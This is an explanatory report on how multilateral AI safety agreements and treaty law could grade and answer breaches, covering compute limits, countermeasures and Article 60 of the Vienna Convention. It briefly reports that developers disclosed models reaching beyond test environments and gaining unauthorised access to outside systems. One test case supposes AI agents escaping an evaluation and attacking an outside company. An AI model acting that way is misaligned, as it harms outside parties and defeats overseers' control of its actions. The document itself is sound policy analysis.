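# Graded consequences for breach in multilateral AI safety agreements

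## Shared AI safety agreements and the present cost of breaking one

In a shared AI safety agreement, AI developers or states promise one another to limit how they build or use artificial intelligence. The promises may cover the size of the models they train, the tests they run before release or the access they give outside inspectors. Parties promise jointly because a developer that slows down alone expects to lose ground to its rivals. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made this argument in a July 2026 statement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they also said the tools for coordinating across the frontier did not yet exist.

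Any AI safety agreement has to deal with parties that break it. Suppose that two states, A and B, agree to limit the training compute of any model, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, to 10^24 FLOP. A's engineers misjudge the length of a run, and it finishes at 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, five per cent over the limit. B finds out, but the agreement has no rule for responding to a breach. B could ask for an explanation, demand that A delete the model, or declare the agreement dead and start a much larger run of its own. A cannot know in advance how B will respond.

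It is harder to decide how to respond to a small overrun than to a secret training run at a hundred times the limit. Ignoring a small overrun may invite another, but ending the agreement over it removes the limit from both sides.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from treaty law and from contracts. States A and B can serve to illustrate it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
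| Commitment | Something a party has promised in the agreement to do or not to do | A promises to train no model above 10^24 FLOP |
| Breach | Failure to keep a commitment, whether deliberate or not | A's run ends five per cent over the limit by mistake |
| Minor breach | The lowest grade in a graded scheme: a breach that the party can correct and that leaves the agreement's purpose achievable | A files a required report nine days late |
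| Serious breach | The middle grade: worse than minor, but not enough to justify ending the agreement | A keeps inspectors out of one data centre for a month |
| Material breach | In treaty law, an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose | A secretly trains a model at a hundred times the limit |
| Remedy | Any consequence that the agreement or the law attaches to a breach, from a request for explanation to expulsion | B demands the records of A's run |
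| Graded scheme | A set of rules that ties heavier remedies to graver breaches | A late report leads to a reminder, a barred inspection to extra inspections |
| Cure period | A fixed time in which a party may correct a breach before a heavier remedy applies | A has 30 days to file the missing report |
| Countermeasure | An otherwise unlawful act by a wronged state, which the law permits temporarily to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance | B withholds goods that it owes A under a trade treaty until A readmits the inspectors |
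| False alarm | A finding of breach against a party that complied | B mistakes a data centre's power use for a forbidden training run, when the chips were only running an existing model |

Two competent lawyers could place the five per cent overrun at different grades on this scale. It is small and A can correct it, which suggests the lowest grade. But it violates the one provision for which the two states made the agreement, and the legal definition of a material breach depends on which provision is violated.

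Suspension, termination and withdrawal are easy to confuse because all three stop an agreement from operating in some respect. Suspension is a temporary stop to some or all rights or duties under the agreement, so it has to be clear whose rights or duties are suspended, and which ones. If B bars A's inspectors from its data centres for three months, B has suspended one of A's rights. Both states remain under the training limit, but A sees less of what B does. If B instead suspends its own duty to respect the limit, it may train a larger model in the meantime, which increases the danger the two states wanted to contain and may harm everyone, not only A.

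Termination permanently ends the agreement, either for all parties or between some of them. In an agreement among states A, B and C, for example, B and C might together end it with A but keep it between themselves. Withdrawal is a party's own exit under the agreement's exit clause, and it doesn't require a breach. B might leave on twelve months' notice after a change of government, even if A had complied throughout. An easy exit clause can undercut a graded scheme, because a party annoyed by a minor breach can leave without showing that the breach was grave.

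### Agreements in place by December 2026

AI companies made their first broad international promises of this sort at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. It would name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model.

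That last promise is strong on paper, but the commitments were voluntary and each company set its own thresholds, so the signatories agreed more on a procedure than on a limit. The text also had no process for deciding whether a company had failed to meet its commitments, and no remedy if it had. A company that published late or without much substance risked little more than criticism.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, covers fewer companies and goes further into their internal arrangements. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) President Donald Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It consists of four layers of control:

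1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
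4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of all these people and oversees the repairs.

The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reproduces most of the accord's wording, and the quoted terms include no penalty for breach. The closest is a duty to remediate. Companies must have processes for resolving issues promptly, but there is no cure period after which a heavier remedy applies. Auditors report their findings to the company's own board, and no quoted term requires sharing them with the other signatories. The signatories have agreed with one another only to meet regularly and work out standards.

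Before the accord was signed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A similar incident in the week after the signing would, on a plain reading, have breached the accord, whether or not it was deliberate. The company's board would have received a report, but the accord spells out no claim for the other five companies and created no new regulatory requirement for a government to enforce. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

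The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far gone no further than agreeing to talk. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. In a fact sheet that appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House described the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what notice each side would give the other. Nearly eight weeks later, the two governments had still not settled the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

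A state can hardly breach a duty to notify before someone has defined what it must report. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up also places no limit on development. At the end of the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule is broader than the second. If an autonomous system shot down a single small drone without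 human involvement, that would breach the first rule but probably not the second.

VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so there is no text to settle the point. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a looser account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Even if both sides are sincere, the understanding may give neither of them anything definite to invoke.

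A party that broke any of these promises would damage its reputation and lose goodwill at the next negotiation. These losses may be large, but nobody has fixed them beforehand, so they depend as much on who finds out and how angry they are as on how serious the breach was. No AI agreement in force is known to contain graded consequences for breach.

### Amodei's proposal for pacing AI development

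The closest thing to a planned shared limit comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would itself be bound by the limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He does not want to halt training, and he sets out three steps that need not come strictly in order.

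Under the first step, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, and they report incidents. Under the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Under the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking into account how hard compliance is to verify.

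Coordination in democratic countries would produce a shared limit among companies. The law firm Holland & Knight, whose main concern is whether antitrust law permits such pacts, describes one possible form, in which a developer whose model shows a certain capability, such as a given success rate at exploiting software vulnerabilities on its own, must obtain certain alignment certifications before developing or deploying the model further. Amodei also suggests limits on training compute, the nature of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

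Compute limits and capability checkpoints would be open to different kinds of breach. If a developer exceeds a compute limit, someone can measure by how much. With a capability checkpoint, the parties are more likely to dispute whether the model had shown the capability at all, and when the developer knew.

Of the steps Amodei outlined, only the use of evaluators has so far been put into practice. Anthropic committed to them unilaterally in September and had begun working with some by November. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that his company would take the same step, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right" but named no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made its promise in exchange for the other's, so if OpenAI dismissed its evaluators, Anthropic would have no duty towards OpenAI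 that it could suspend in response. Amodei's outline provides for people who would detect a breach but attaches no consequence to one.

Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the newest text in this line. It proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and pacing of the frontier.

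If a statute set a speed limit, a company that broke it would answer to a regulator or a court, and its competitors would still be bound. This would avoid the most dangerous question about breach, which is whether the wronged parties may stop complying themselves. That question remains for agreements between states, because states have no regulator above them.

### A draft treaty with numbers

For limits precise enough to reason about, one has to turn to a treaty that no state has adopted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. They want a coalition under the United States and China to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, that is, AI substantially smarter than humans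 at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Besides articles on breach, protective action and withdrawal, the draft contains these duties:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs the approval of the coalition's authorities, who also monitor it. Smaller runs need neither approval nor monitoring.
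- Anyone who gathers more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place must do so in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Parties must accept inspections. At the start, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low by industry standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would have forbidden both. Scher and his co-authors chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. In 2025, a run that exceeded the ceiling by five per cent, at 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, would have used far less compute than the training of models that anyone could already download. But Scher and his co-authors expect better algorithms and data to yield more capable models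 from the same compute, so the same overrun could be more serious some years into the treaty.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training because an owner with too few chips to need monitoring can reach the forbidden range only very slowly. If each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, around half of its rated maximum at low precision, 16 of them need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A seventeenth chip in the same room would be a breach, and it would shorten those two years by about six weeks. A thousand hidden chips would breach the same rule and reach the 10^24 ceiling in about twelve days.

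## Material breach and lesser breach in treaty law

If A and B had agreed only on a training limit, general international law would determine what B could do about a breach by A. It divides breaches into two classes, material and lesser. A material breach can justify suspending or ending the treaty. After a lesser breach, the treaty stays in force, but A still owes B a remedy and B may pressure A to provide it. There is no class in between, so a nine-day delay in filing a report and a month without inspections could fall into the same class.

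### The Vienna Convention and custom

Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules on material breach. The Convention entered into force on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties. It governs written agreements between states, so it does not cover the White House Accord or the Seoul commitments. It applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. Contracts between companies fall under a separate doctrine of material breach in contract law.

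China is a party to the Convention, but the United States signed it and never ratified it. An AI treaty between the two would therefore fall under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as law.

This probably makes little difference for Article 60. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that the Convention's rules on termination for breach codified existing custom in many respects, and it took the same view in 1997. The evidence for that view is thinner than one might expect. The International Law Commission, the body of UN lawyers that prepared the Convention, conceded in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that it could not practicably sort the articles into existing law and new law. Briggs objected in *Unilateral Denunciation of Treaties* that the Court had produced no evidence for a general right to terminate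 a treaty for breach. Still, a government that argued today that Article 60 was not custom would be contradicting the Court's stated view.

### Article 60 paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 covers treaties between two states. If one commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for terminating the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part. The word "invoke" limits what the other state can do. As the International Law Commission explained in its commentary, no breach, however serious, ends a treaty automatically, and a state cannot simply allege a violation and declare the treaty over. If the accused state denies the breach or its gravity, the two states must try to settle the dispute peacefully.

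Paragraph 2 covers treaties with more parties. Suppose that A, B, C and D share a training limit and A commits a material breach. The others may respond in three ways:

1. B, C and D may act together. If they agree unanimously, they may suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or terminate it, either between themselves and A or among all four.
2. A state that the breach specially affects may act alone, but it may only suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, between itself and A. If A had stolen B's model to use in the forbidden run, B would probably qualify.
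3. Any state other than A may act alone and suspend the treaty with respect to itself, and so towards everyone. This applies only if the treaty is of such a character that a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every party as regards further performance.

A single wronged state cannot terminate a multilateral treaty under Article 60. The Commission reasoned that the other parties also have interests in the treaty and that suspension normally protects a wronged state well enough.

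The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind when it drafted the rule that lets a state suspend a treaty towards all other parties. If A secretly arms, B gains little by suspending its duties towards A alone, because B cannot arm against A and remain disarmed towards C and D. Lawyers call these duties interdependent obligations because each party performs on the understanding that all the others do. The Commission's draft would have let B suspend outright. The states that adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties changed the wording so that B may only invoke the breach as a ground for suspending, as a specially affected state may.

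Paragraph 3 defines a material breach as a repudiation that the Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

Paragraph 4 of Article 60 preserves any provision in the treaty itself that applies to a breach. The parties to an AI treaty could therefore define material breach by the size of an overrun, require a vote before any party suspends, or rule out suspension of the training limit. Ideally, the treaty would state whether such rules replace Article 60 or add to it, because paragraph 4 does not make them exclusive.

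Paragraph 5 exempts provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character, particularly bans on reprisals against protected people. If one state mistreats prisoners of war, its enemy still may not do the same. Governments added this paragraph at the Vienna conference by 88 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to the International Law Commission (2001). A limit on AI training also protects people, but a court might well refuse to group an AI treaty with the Geneva Conventions. Drafters who want the same protection for safety duties should write it into the text.

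### Notice under Article 65

Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that invokes a material breach must notify the other parties in writing of its claim, the measure it proposes and its reasons. It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, the state may carry out the measure. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If that fails within twelve months, any of them may start conciliation under Article 66, which leads to a non-binding report.

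The thousand hidden chips that could reach the ceiling of MIRI's draft treaty in about twelve days could reach it seven times in three months. B would presumably plead special urgency, which the Convention does not define. That plea would be much weaker if A's run had already finished slightly over the limit and the model was not being used.

The exact procedure is less certain to bind a state outside the Convention, such as the United States. In the 1997 case, Hungary and Slovakia agreed that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect custom and contain principles based on good faith. Their agreement supports a duty to give notice and a reasonable time to answer, but not necessarily a three-month waiting period.

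If a treaty has a clause sending disputes to a court, that clause still applies after one party unilaterally suspends the treaty. The International Court of Justice held this in 1972, reasoning that one purpose of such a clause may be to test whether the suspension was valid.

### The importance of the provision and the size of the violation

Article 60 defines a material breach by the importance of the violated provision, regardless of how large the violation was, how much harm it did or whether anyone intended it. This is the central difficulty in applying the article to a safety agreement, because the most important provision may also be the easiest to violate by a small amount.

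Suppose A finishes a training run at 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP, four per cent over the limit. The limit is essential to the treaty's purpose, so on a literal reading of paragraph 3 the overrun is a material breach, just as a run at a hundred times the limit would be.

The drafting history neither supports nor excludes such a mechanical result. The International Law Commission knew that jurists were divided. Some wanted a broad right to abandon a treaty after a breach, because international law had no effective machinery for enforcing treaties. Others feared that a state might allege "a trivial or even fictitious breach" as a pretext for leaving a treaty it had come to dislike. The Commission also noted that, in many past cases, the state denouncing a treaty had decided to do so for reasons other than the breach. Its members agreed unanimously that the right to suspend or terminate a treaty must be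 limited to serious breaches.

The Commission decided against calling serious breaches "fundamental" because the word might suggest that only provisions touching a treaty's central purpose counted. It also wanted to cover ancillary provisions that a state considered essential to making the treaty work, since the state may have joined because of them. It chose "material", which covered more kinds of provision, but never added a test for the size of the violation. The commentary therefore requires a serious breach, while the definition requires only the breach of an essential provision.

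The choice of reading matters a great deal for AI agreements. Duties to report training runs and admit inspectors are ancillary to the limit, but few states would accept the limit without them, so both are probably essential in the Commission's sense. On the literal reading, even a report filed nine days late could then be a material breach.

Two other readings avoid this result. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third* (1987), a summary of foreign relations law by American jurists, counts only a significant violation of an essential provision as a material breach. On that reading, A's overrun is probably too small, since four per cent more compute is unlikely to make a noticeably more capable model. But lawyers could still argue about whether the violation is significant, for example if A exceeded the limit on purpose to see how B would react, or did so for the fifth time.

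On the third reading, a breach is material only if it defeats the treaty's purpose. This has some support in older cases. In the Tacna-Arica arbitration of the 1920s, Peru claimed that Chile's conduct had released Peru from a duty to hold a plebiscite in a disputed territory. The arbitrator, US President Calvin Coolidge, ruled that abuses could end such an agreement only if they created conditions serious enough to frustrate its purpose, and he found that Chile's had not. Under this test, a four per cent overrun isn't close to material, as long as A can delete the model or place it under supervision.

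The readings give the following results for four breaches of a treaty with a training limit:

| Breach | Any violation of an essential provision | A significant violation of an essential provision | A violation that defeats the treaty's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental overrun of four per cent | Material | Probably not material | Not material |
| Secret run at a hundred times the limit | Material | Material | Material, unless the parties can still contain the model |
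| Report filed nine days late | Material if the reporting duty is essential | Not material | Not material |
| Permanent refusal of all inspections | Material | Material | Probably material, since nobody can verify the limit any longer |

The literal reading follows the wording of paragraph 3 and gives the parties a clear line. Small overruns can accumulate, and eighteen in a row of four per cent, each measured from the last, would double the limit. But the literal reading also gives every party grounds to leave the treaty over an arithmetic error, which is the abuse the Commission feared. The reading based on effect prevents this but sets a high bar, and a state may not know whether a dangerous run has defeated the treaty's purpose until it is too late to respond. Recent decisions lean towards the purpose of the treaty, but none of them concerned a numerical limit.

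### Namibia, the Danube dams and the Croatian border

International judges have ruled on termination for breach in three prominent cases. They found breaches in all three but upheld the termination only in the oldest.

South Africa had administered South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate. In 1966 the UN General Assembly declared the mandate terminated because South Africa had failed to fulfil its obligations. South Africa stayed, and the Security Council asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences followed for other states. South Africa argued that the General Assembly should have investigated the facts in detail first. It also argued that apartheid was not a breach unless someone proved that South Africa had acted for a purpose other than the inhabitants' welfare.

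In its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It called the duty to submit to supervision and render reports "an essential part of the Mandate" and considered South Africa's failure to comply beyond dispute. It found South Africa's intentions in applying apartheid irrelevant because the laws and decrees were a matter of public record. The Court concluded that the termination was valid and that South Africa had to withdraw. It adopted the first operative clause by thirteen votes to two.

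*Dissenting opinion of Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice*, one of the two dissents, argues that the General Assembly had no power to revoke the mandate. It adds that if such a power existed, only fundamental breaches could justify its use, so the Court's whole opinion would fail if the Court had not shown such breaches.

For an AI treaty, the useful part of the Namibia opinion is its treatment of reporting, which suggests that a state can commit a material breach by refusing all supervision, even if nobody detects a forbidden training run. But South Africa had rejected supervision for years and was openly violating the rights of the people in its charge, so the case offers little guidance on a single late report. It also concerned an international organisation with supervisory authority ending an administrator's rights, not one treaty party releasing itself from its own duties.

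The other two cases are closer to a dispute between treaty partners. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental risks. Czechoslovakia then built an alternative on its own territory that would divert most of the river. On 19 May 1992, Hungary gave notice that it would terminate the treaty on 25 May. Czechoslovakia began diverting the Danube that October.

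The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that both states had acted unlawfully and that the treaty was still in force. Only a material breach of the treaty itself could justify terminating it. Violations of other treaties or of general international law might allow countermeasures but not termination. Constructing the works did not breach the treaty, and Czechoslovakia broke it only when it diverted the river, so Hungary's notice of termination came too early. Hungary had also helped bring about the situation by its own earlier breach and could not rely on it as an innocent party could.

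The ruling is relevant to states that watch each other's data centres. Suppose state B sees state A building a facility large enough for a forbidden run and immediately terminates the treaty. If the treaty limits only training and not construction, B has probably acted before any breach, and B will find it harder to recover its legal position once A starts the run.

In the third case, Croatia and Slovenia agreed in 2009 to submit their land and sea border to arbitration. In July 2015, newspapers published recordings of the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed discussing the tribunal's confidential deliberations with an official representing Slovenia. Croatia declared that it was entitled to end the arbitration agreement under Article 60. The arbitrator resigned, and the tribunal's president later filled the vacant seats with new members from other countries.

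In a partial award of June 2016, the reconstituted tribunal found unanimously that Slovenia had violated the agreement. But it held that Croatia could not terminate it, because the breach had not defeated the agreement's object and purpose. The states had wanted a peaceful and final settlement of the border, and the reconstituted tribunal could still provide one.

Of the three cases, this one most clearly supports a reading based on effect. Secret contact with an arbitrator breaches an essential part of an arbitration agreement, yet the tribunal still asked whether the parties could repair the damage. The same approach would favour keeping the treaty in force after A's four per cent overrun if A deletes the model and accepts a check of its records. However, other courts need not follow the award. The tribunal was also ruling on its own continued existence, and Croatia, which had withdrawn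 from the proceedings, never accepted the result.

### Answering a lesser breach by countermeasure

B may have a remedy even if A's overrun is not material. Under the law of state responsibility, any breach obliges A to stop, if the breach is continuing, and to make reparation. A might restore the earlier situation by deleting the model, pay compensation for any damage, or give satisfaction, such as an apology. If A refuses, B may take a countermeasure by not performing a duty it owes A.

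Suspension under Article 60 affects the treaty duty itself, whereas a countermeasure leaves the duty in force and temporarily excuses B for not performing it. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54 of its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts often rely on them as a statement of customary international law.

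Suppose that B has promised in a separate trade agreement to deliver advanced chips to A. After the overrun, B could proceed as follows:

1. B calls on A to fulfil its obligations, for instance by deleting the model and providing the records of the run.
2. B notifies A that it has decided to hold back a shipment of chips, and offers to negotiate. It may give this notice together with its demand.
3. B withholds the shipment. If A were about to move assets out of reach, B could take urgent measures to preserve its rights before giving notice.
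4. B delivers the chips as soon as A has complied.

B may withhold the chips only to induce A to comply, not to punish it. Once A has deleted the model and made good any damage, B has no ground for withholding them. The Commission considers it highly unlikely that B could lawfully continue merely because A had refused to apologise. B must also stop if the breach has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, as long as A takes part in good faith.

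When B takes countermeasures, it may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with A's embassies, and it must still follow any dispute procedure that applies between the two states. The parties to a treaty can restrict countermeasures further. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, need authorisation from its Dispute Settlement Body before they suspend trade concessions in response to another member's failure to comply with a ruling.

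If B had never promised to sell chips to A, it could stop the sales at any time without meeting these conditions, unless another treaty forbade it. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. Cutting voluntary aid or limiting diplomatic contacts is also retorsion if no treaty forbids it. Because retorsion need not be proportionate, much of the pressure a powerful state can put on another falls outside the law of countermeasures. An AI treaty could close this gap by specifying which export restrictions a party may impose after a minor breach.

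Under the Commission's articles, a state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If A turns out to have complied, B is in breach, and an honest mistake does not by itself excuse it. If B withheld the chips because it misread the power use of A's data centre, it could owe A compensation. This gives B a reason to inspect before it acts, although A may be refusing inspection.

Proportionality is harder to apply than the other conditions. Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. The leading example is the Air Services award of 1978. France had refused to let Pan Am change to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast to Paris. The United States responded with an order suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which would have cost Air France more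 than the refusal had cost Pan Am.

The arbitrators nevertheless accepted the American measure because it was not clearly disproportionate. They considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, since the United States had similar agreements with many other countries. They admitted that they could judge proportionality only approximately. One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, agreed with the legal analysis but seriously doubted that the measures were proportionate.

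In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice was less lenient. Hungary breached the treaty by refusing to finish the project, but Czechoslovakia could not lawfully respond by diverting the river, because the diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource and continued to affect the ecology of the riverbank. The International Law Commission followed the Court in requiring states to show that their response was commensurate, since a rule against only clearly disproportionate measures might have left too much room for abuse.

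On these standards, B could probably delay one shipment of chips in response to a four per cent overrun. It could argue, as the United States did over Pan Am, that a small breach of a central rule raises an important point of principle. Stopping all trade in computing equipment for years would be much harder to defend, even if B called the measure temporary.

### Answering in kind

B does not have to respond by suspending the same kind of duty that A violated. The International Law Commission considered limiting states to countermeasures in kind but rejected this, partly because it would reward a state for committing outrages that its victim was unwilling to repeat. But it added that suspending the same duty, or a closely related one, is more likely to be necessary and proportionate. In the Air Services dispute, for example, both sides restricted flights.

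This advice is hard to apply to a safety treaty, because the response closest in kind to a four per cent overrun by A is a four per cent overrun by B. If France and the United States ground some of each other's flights, the harm falls mainly on the two countries' airlines and passengers. But if B joins A in exceeding a limit meant to prevent a loss of control over AI, they expose everyone, including themselves, to a second risky run.

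Suppose, for illustration, that each run above the limit carries an independent one per cent chance of a catastrophe. A's breach then creates a risk of one per cent. If B responds with its own run above the limit, it may punish A, but it also makes itself less safe, because the combined risk rises to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. If C and D follow, the risk rises to about 3.9 per cent.

One obstacle to this response is that the law of countermeasures lets B withhold only what it owes to A. In a treaty among four states, B also owes compliance with the training limit to C and D, and a countermeasure against A does not excuse a breach of B's duties to them. A treaty between A and B alone avoids this obstacle, although people in other countries would face the same danger.

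The other obstacle is that Article 49 requires states, as far as possible, to choose measures that allow them to resume performance later. B can deliver a delayed shipment of chips later. It can also return to the training limit after a larger run, but by then the model exists, the engineers have learned from it and someone may have copied it. Because the duty is not absolute, this alone may not make the run unlawful, but B should use a less permanent way to put pressure on A if it has one.

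Under Article 60, B could still invoke A's breach as a ground for suspending its own duties towards everyone, if the breach is material and the treaty consists of interdependent obligations. The Commission reasoned that a state may need weapons to protect itself from an opponent that has secretly armed, and that other parties cannot reasonably expect it to remain defenceless.

Whether this reasoning applies to AI depends on the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. If B fears that A will use a more capable model for cyberattacks or to gain a military advantage, training a stronger model may help B defend itself, and the comparison with disarmament holds. But B cannot protect itself from a loss of control over A's model by training another that it might also fail to control. An AI treaty may well address both dangers, so the same suspension could make B safer from an attack but less safe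 from an accident.

Lawyers face a related problem in classifying the duties. A treaty limit may be interdependent, meaning that each party restrains itself because the others do. It may instead protect a collective interest, as human rights treaties do, where one state's violation gives the others no reason to violate it too. A limit on dangerous training has features of both. When governments discussed the Commission's articles at the UN in 2001, one delegation warned that the two categories were hard to tell apart in practice, according to the United Nations.

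The type of duty breached affects which states may respond. If state A breaches an interdependent duty in a way that radically changes the position of all the other parties, another party, C, counts as an injured state and may take countermeasures even if it has suffered no particular damage. If the duty protects only a collective interest and the breach does not specially affect C, C can demand that A stop, but it is disputed whether C may also take countermeasures. The International Law Commission considered state practice too limited to support a rule, so Article 54 of its articles on state responsibility leaves the question open.

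The size of a breach matters under the law of state responsibility, which requires that the particular breach radically change the position of the other parties. Four per cent of extra compute hardly does so. Article 60 is worded more loosely, because its test concerns the character of the treaty and the effect a material breach of it would have. On a literal reading of both of the article's tests, a state might therefore claim the right to suspend its own limit over an overrun too small to make it an injured state under the Commission's later articles.

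Withdrawing A's benefits avoids much of this trouble. Article 60 allows the parties to suspend a treaty in part, so after a material breach they could unanimously suspend A's right to vote, receive chips or use shared computing facilities, while keeping every safety duty in force. After a lesser breach, B could withhold similar benefits as a countermeasure if it owes them only to A. Similarly, in 2023 the United States withheld data and notifications from Russia under the New START nuclear treaty but kept to the treaty's warhead limits.

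Some treaty benefits also protect safety. If one state stops warning another about a dangerous flaw in a widely used model, the second state loses a benefit and everyone may face a higher risk. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice told states to avoid dealings that would entrench South Africa's authority over the territory, but it made an exception for acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring them would harm the inhabitants. An AI treaty could likewise exempt incident warnings and safety research from any suspension.

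This approach depends on A having something to lose. A state that makes its own chips and trains its own models may get little from the treaty apart from the other parties' restraint. Unless the others had given A some further benefit when they made the agreement, they would have little to withhold without relaxing the safety duties themselves.

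## How commitments and breaches can be graded

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, whether a breach is material depends on the importance of the violated provision. Under the law of countermeasures, the gravity of the particular act also matters. People often merge these two gradings, but an AI safety agreement should keep them separate. The parties can settle the importance of a commitment when they draft the text, since it is the same whoever breaks it, but somebody has to judge the gravity of a breach afterwards, based on what happened.

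Most commitments in an AI safety agreement fall into three classes. Core limits restrict the dangerous activity itself, for example by capping training compute or requiring parties to keep models under test away from outside systems. Verification duties, such as admitting inspectors, let the other parties check compliance with the core limits. Reporting duties require a party to supply information, such as a list of its AI chips, on a schedule.

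A training run one per cent over the ceiling is a slight breach of a very important commitment. A party that leaves a whole data centre off its chip list for years commits a very serious breach, though only of a reporting duty.

Six test cases can show how well a grading method works. They assume the compute limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a duty to contain models during testing, and a 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors.

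- Case A: A party files its chip declaration nine days late. The declaration is complete.
- Case B: The authorities approve a training run of 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A hardware fault forces the engineers to restart from a saved copy, and the repeated work brings the total to 1.04 × 10^24, four per cent over the limit. The party reports this the same week.
- Case C: AI agents escape from an evaluation and attack an outside company.
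- Case D: A party refuses inspectors entry for 60 hours.
- Case E: A party trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a cluster that it has hidden.
- Case F: A party exceeds the training limit by four per cent eight times in a year and reports each overrun.

### The factors of gravity

Eight factors bear on the gravity of a breach:

| Factor | Meaning | Less grave | Graver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How far the party departed from the commitment | Four per cent over the limit | Three times the limit |
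| Duration | How long the breach lasted | Nine days | A year |
| Intent | Whether the party meant to breach, or how careless it was | A mistake despite reasonable precautions | A deliberate decision |
| Concealment | Whether the party hid the breach | Open records | False records |
| Harm or risk | The damage done, or the danger created | No plausible danger | Injury to outsiders, or a real chance of catastrophe |
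| Reversibility | Whether the party can undo the effects | It deletes the only copy of the model | Someone has already copied the model |
| Repetition | Whether the party has done it before | First breach | Eighth breach in a year |
| Self-reporting | Whether the party came forward, and when | Before anyone else knew | Never |

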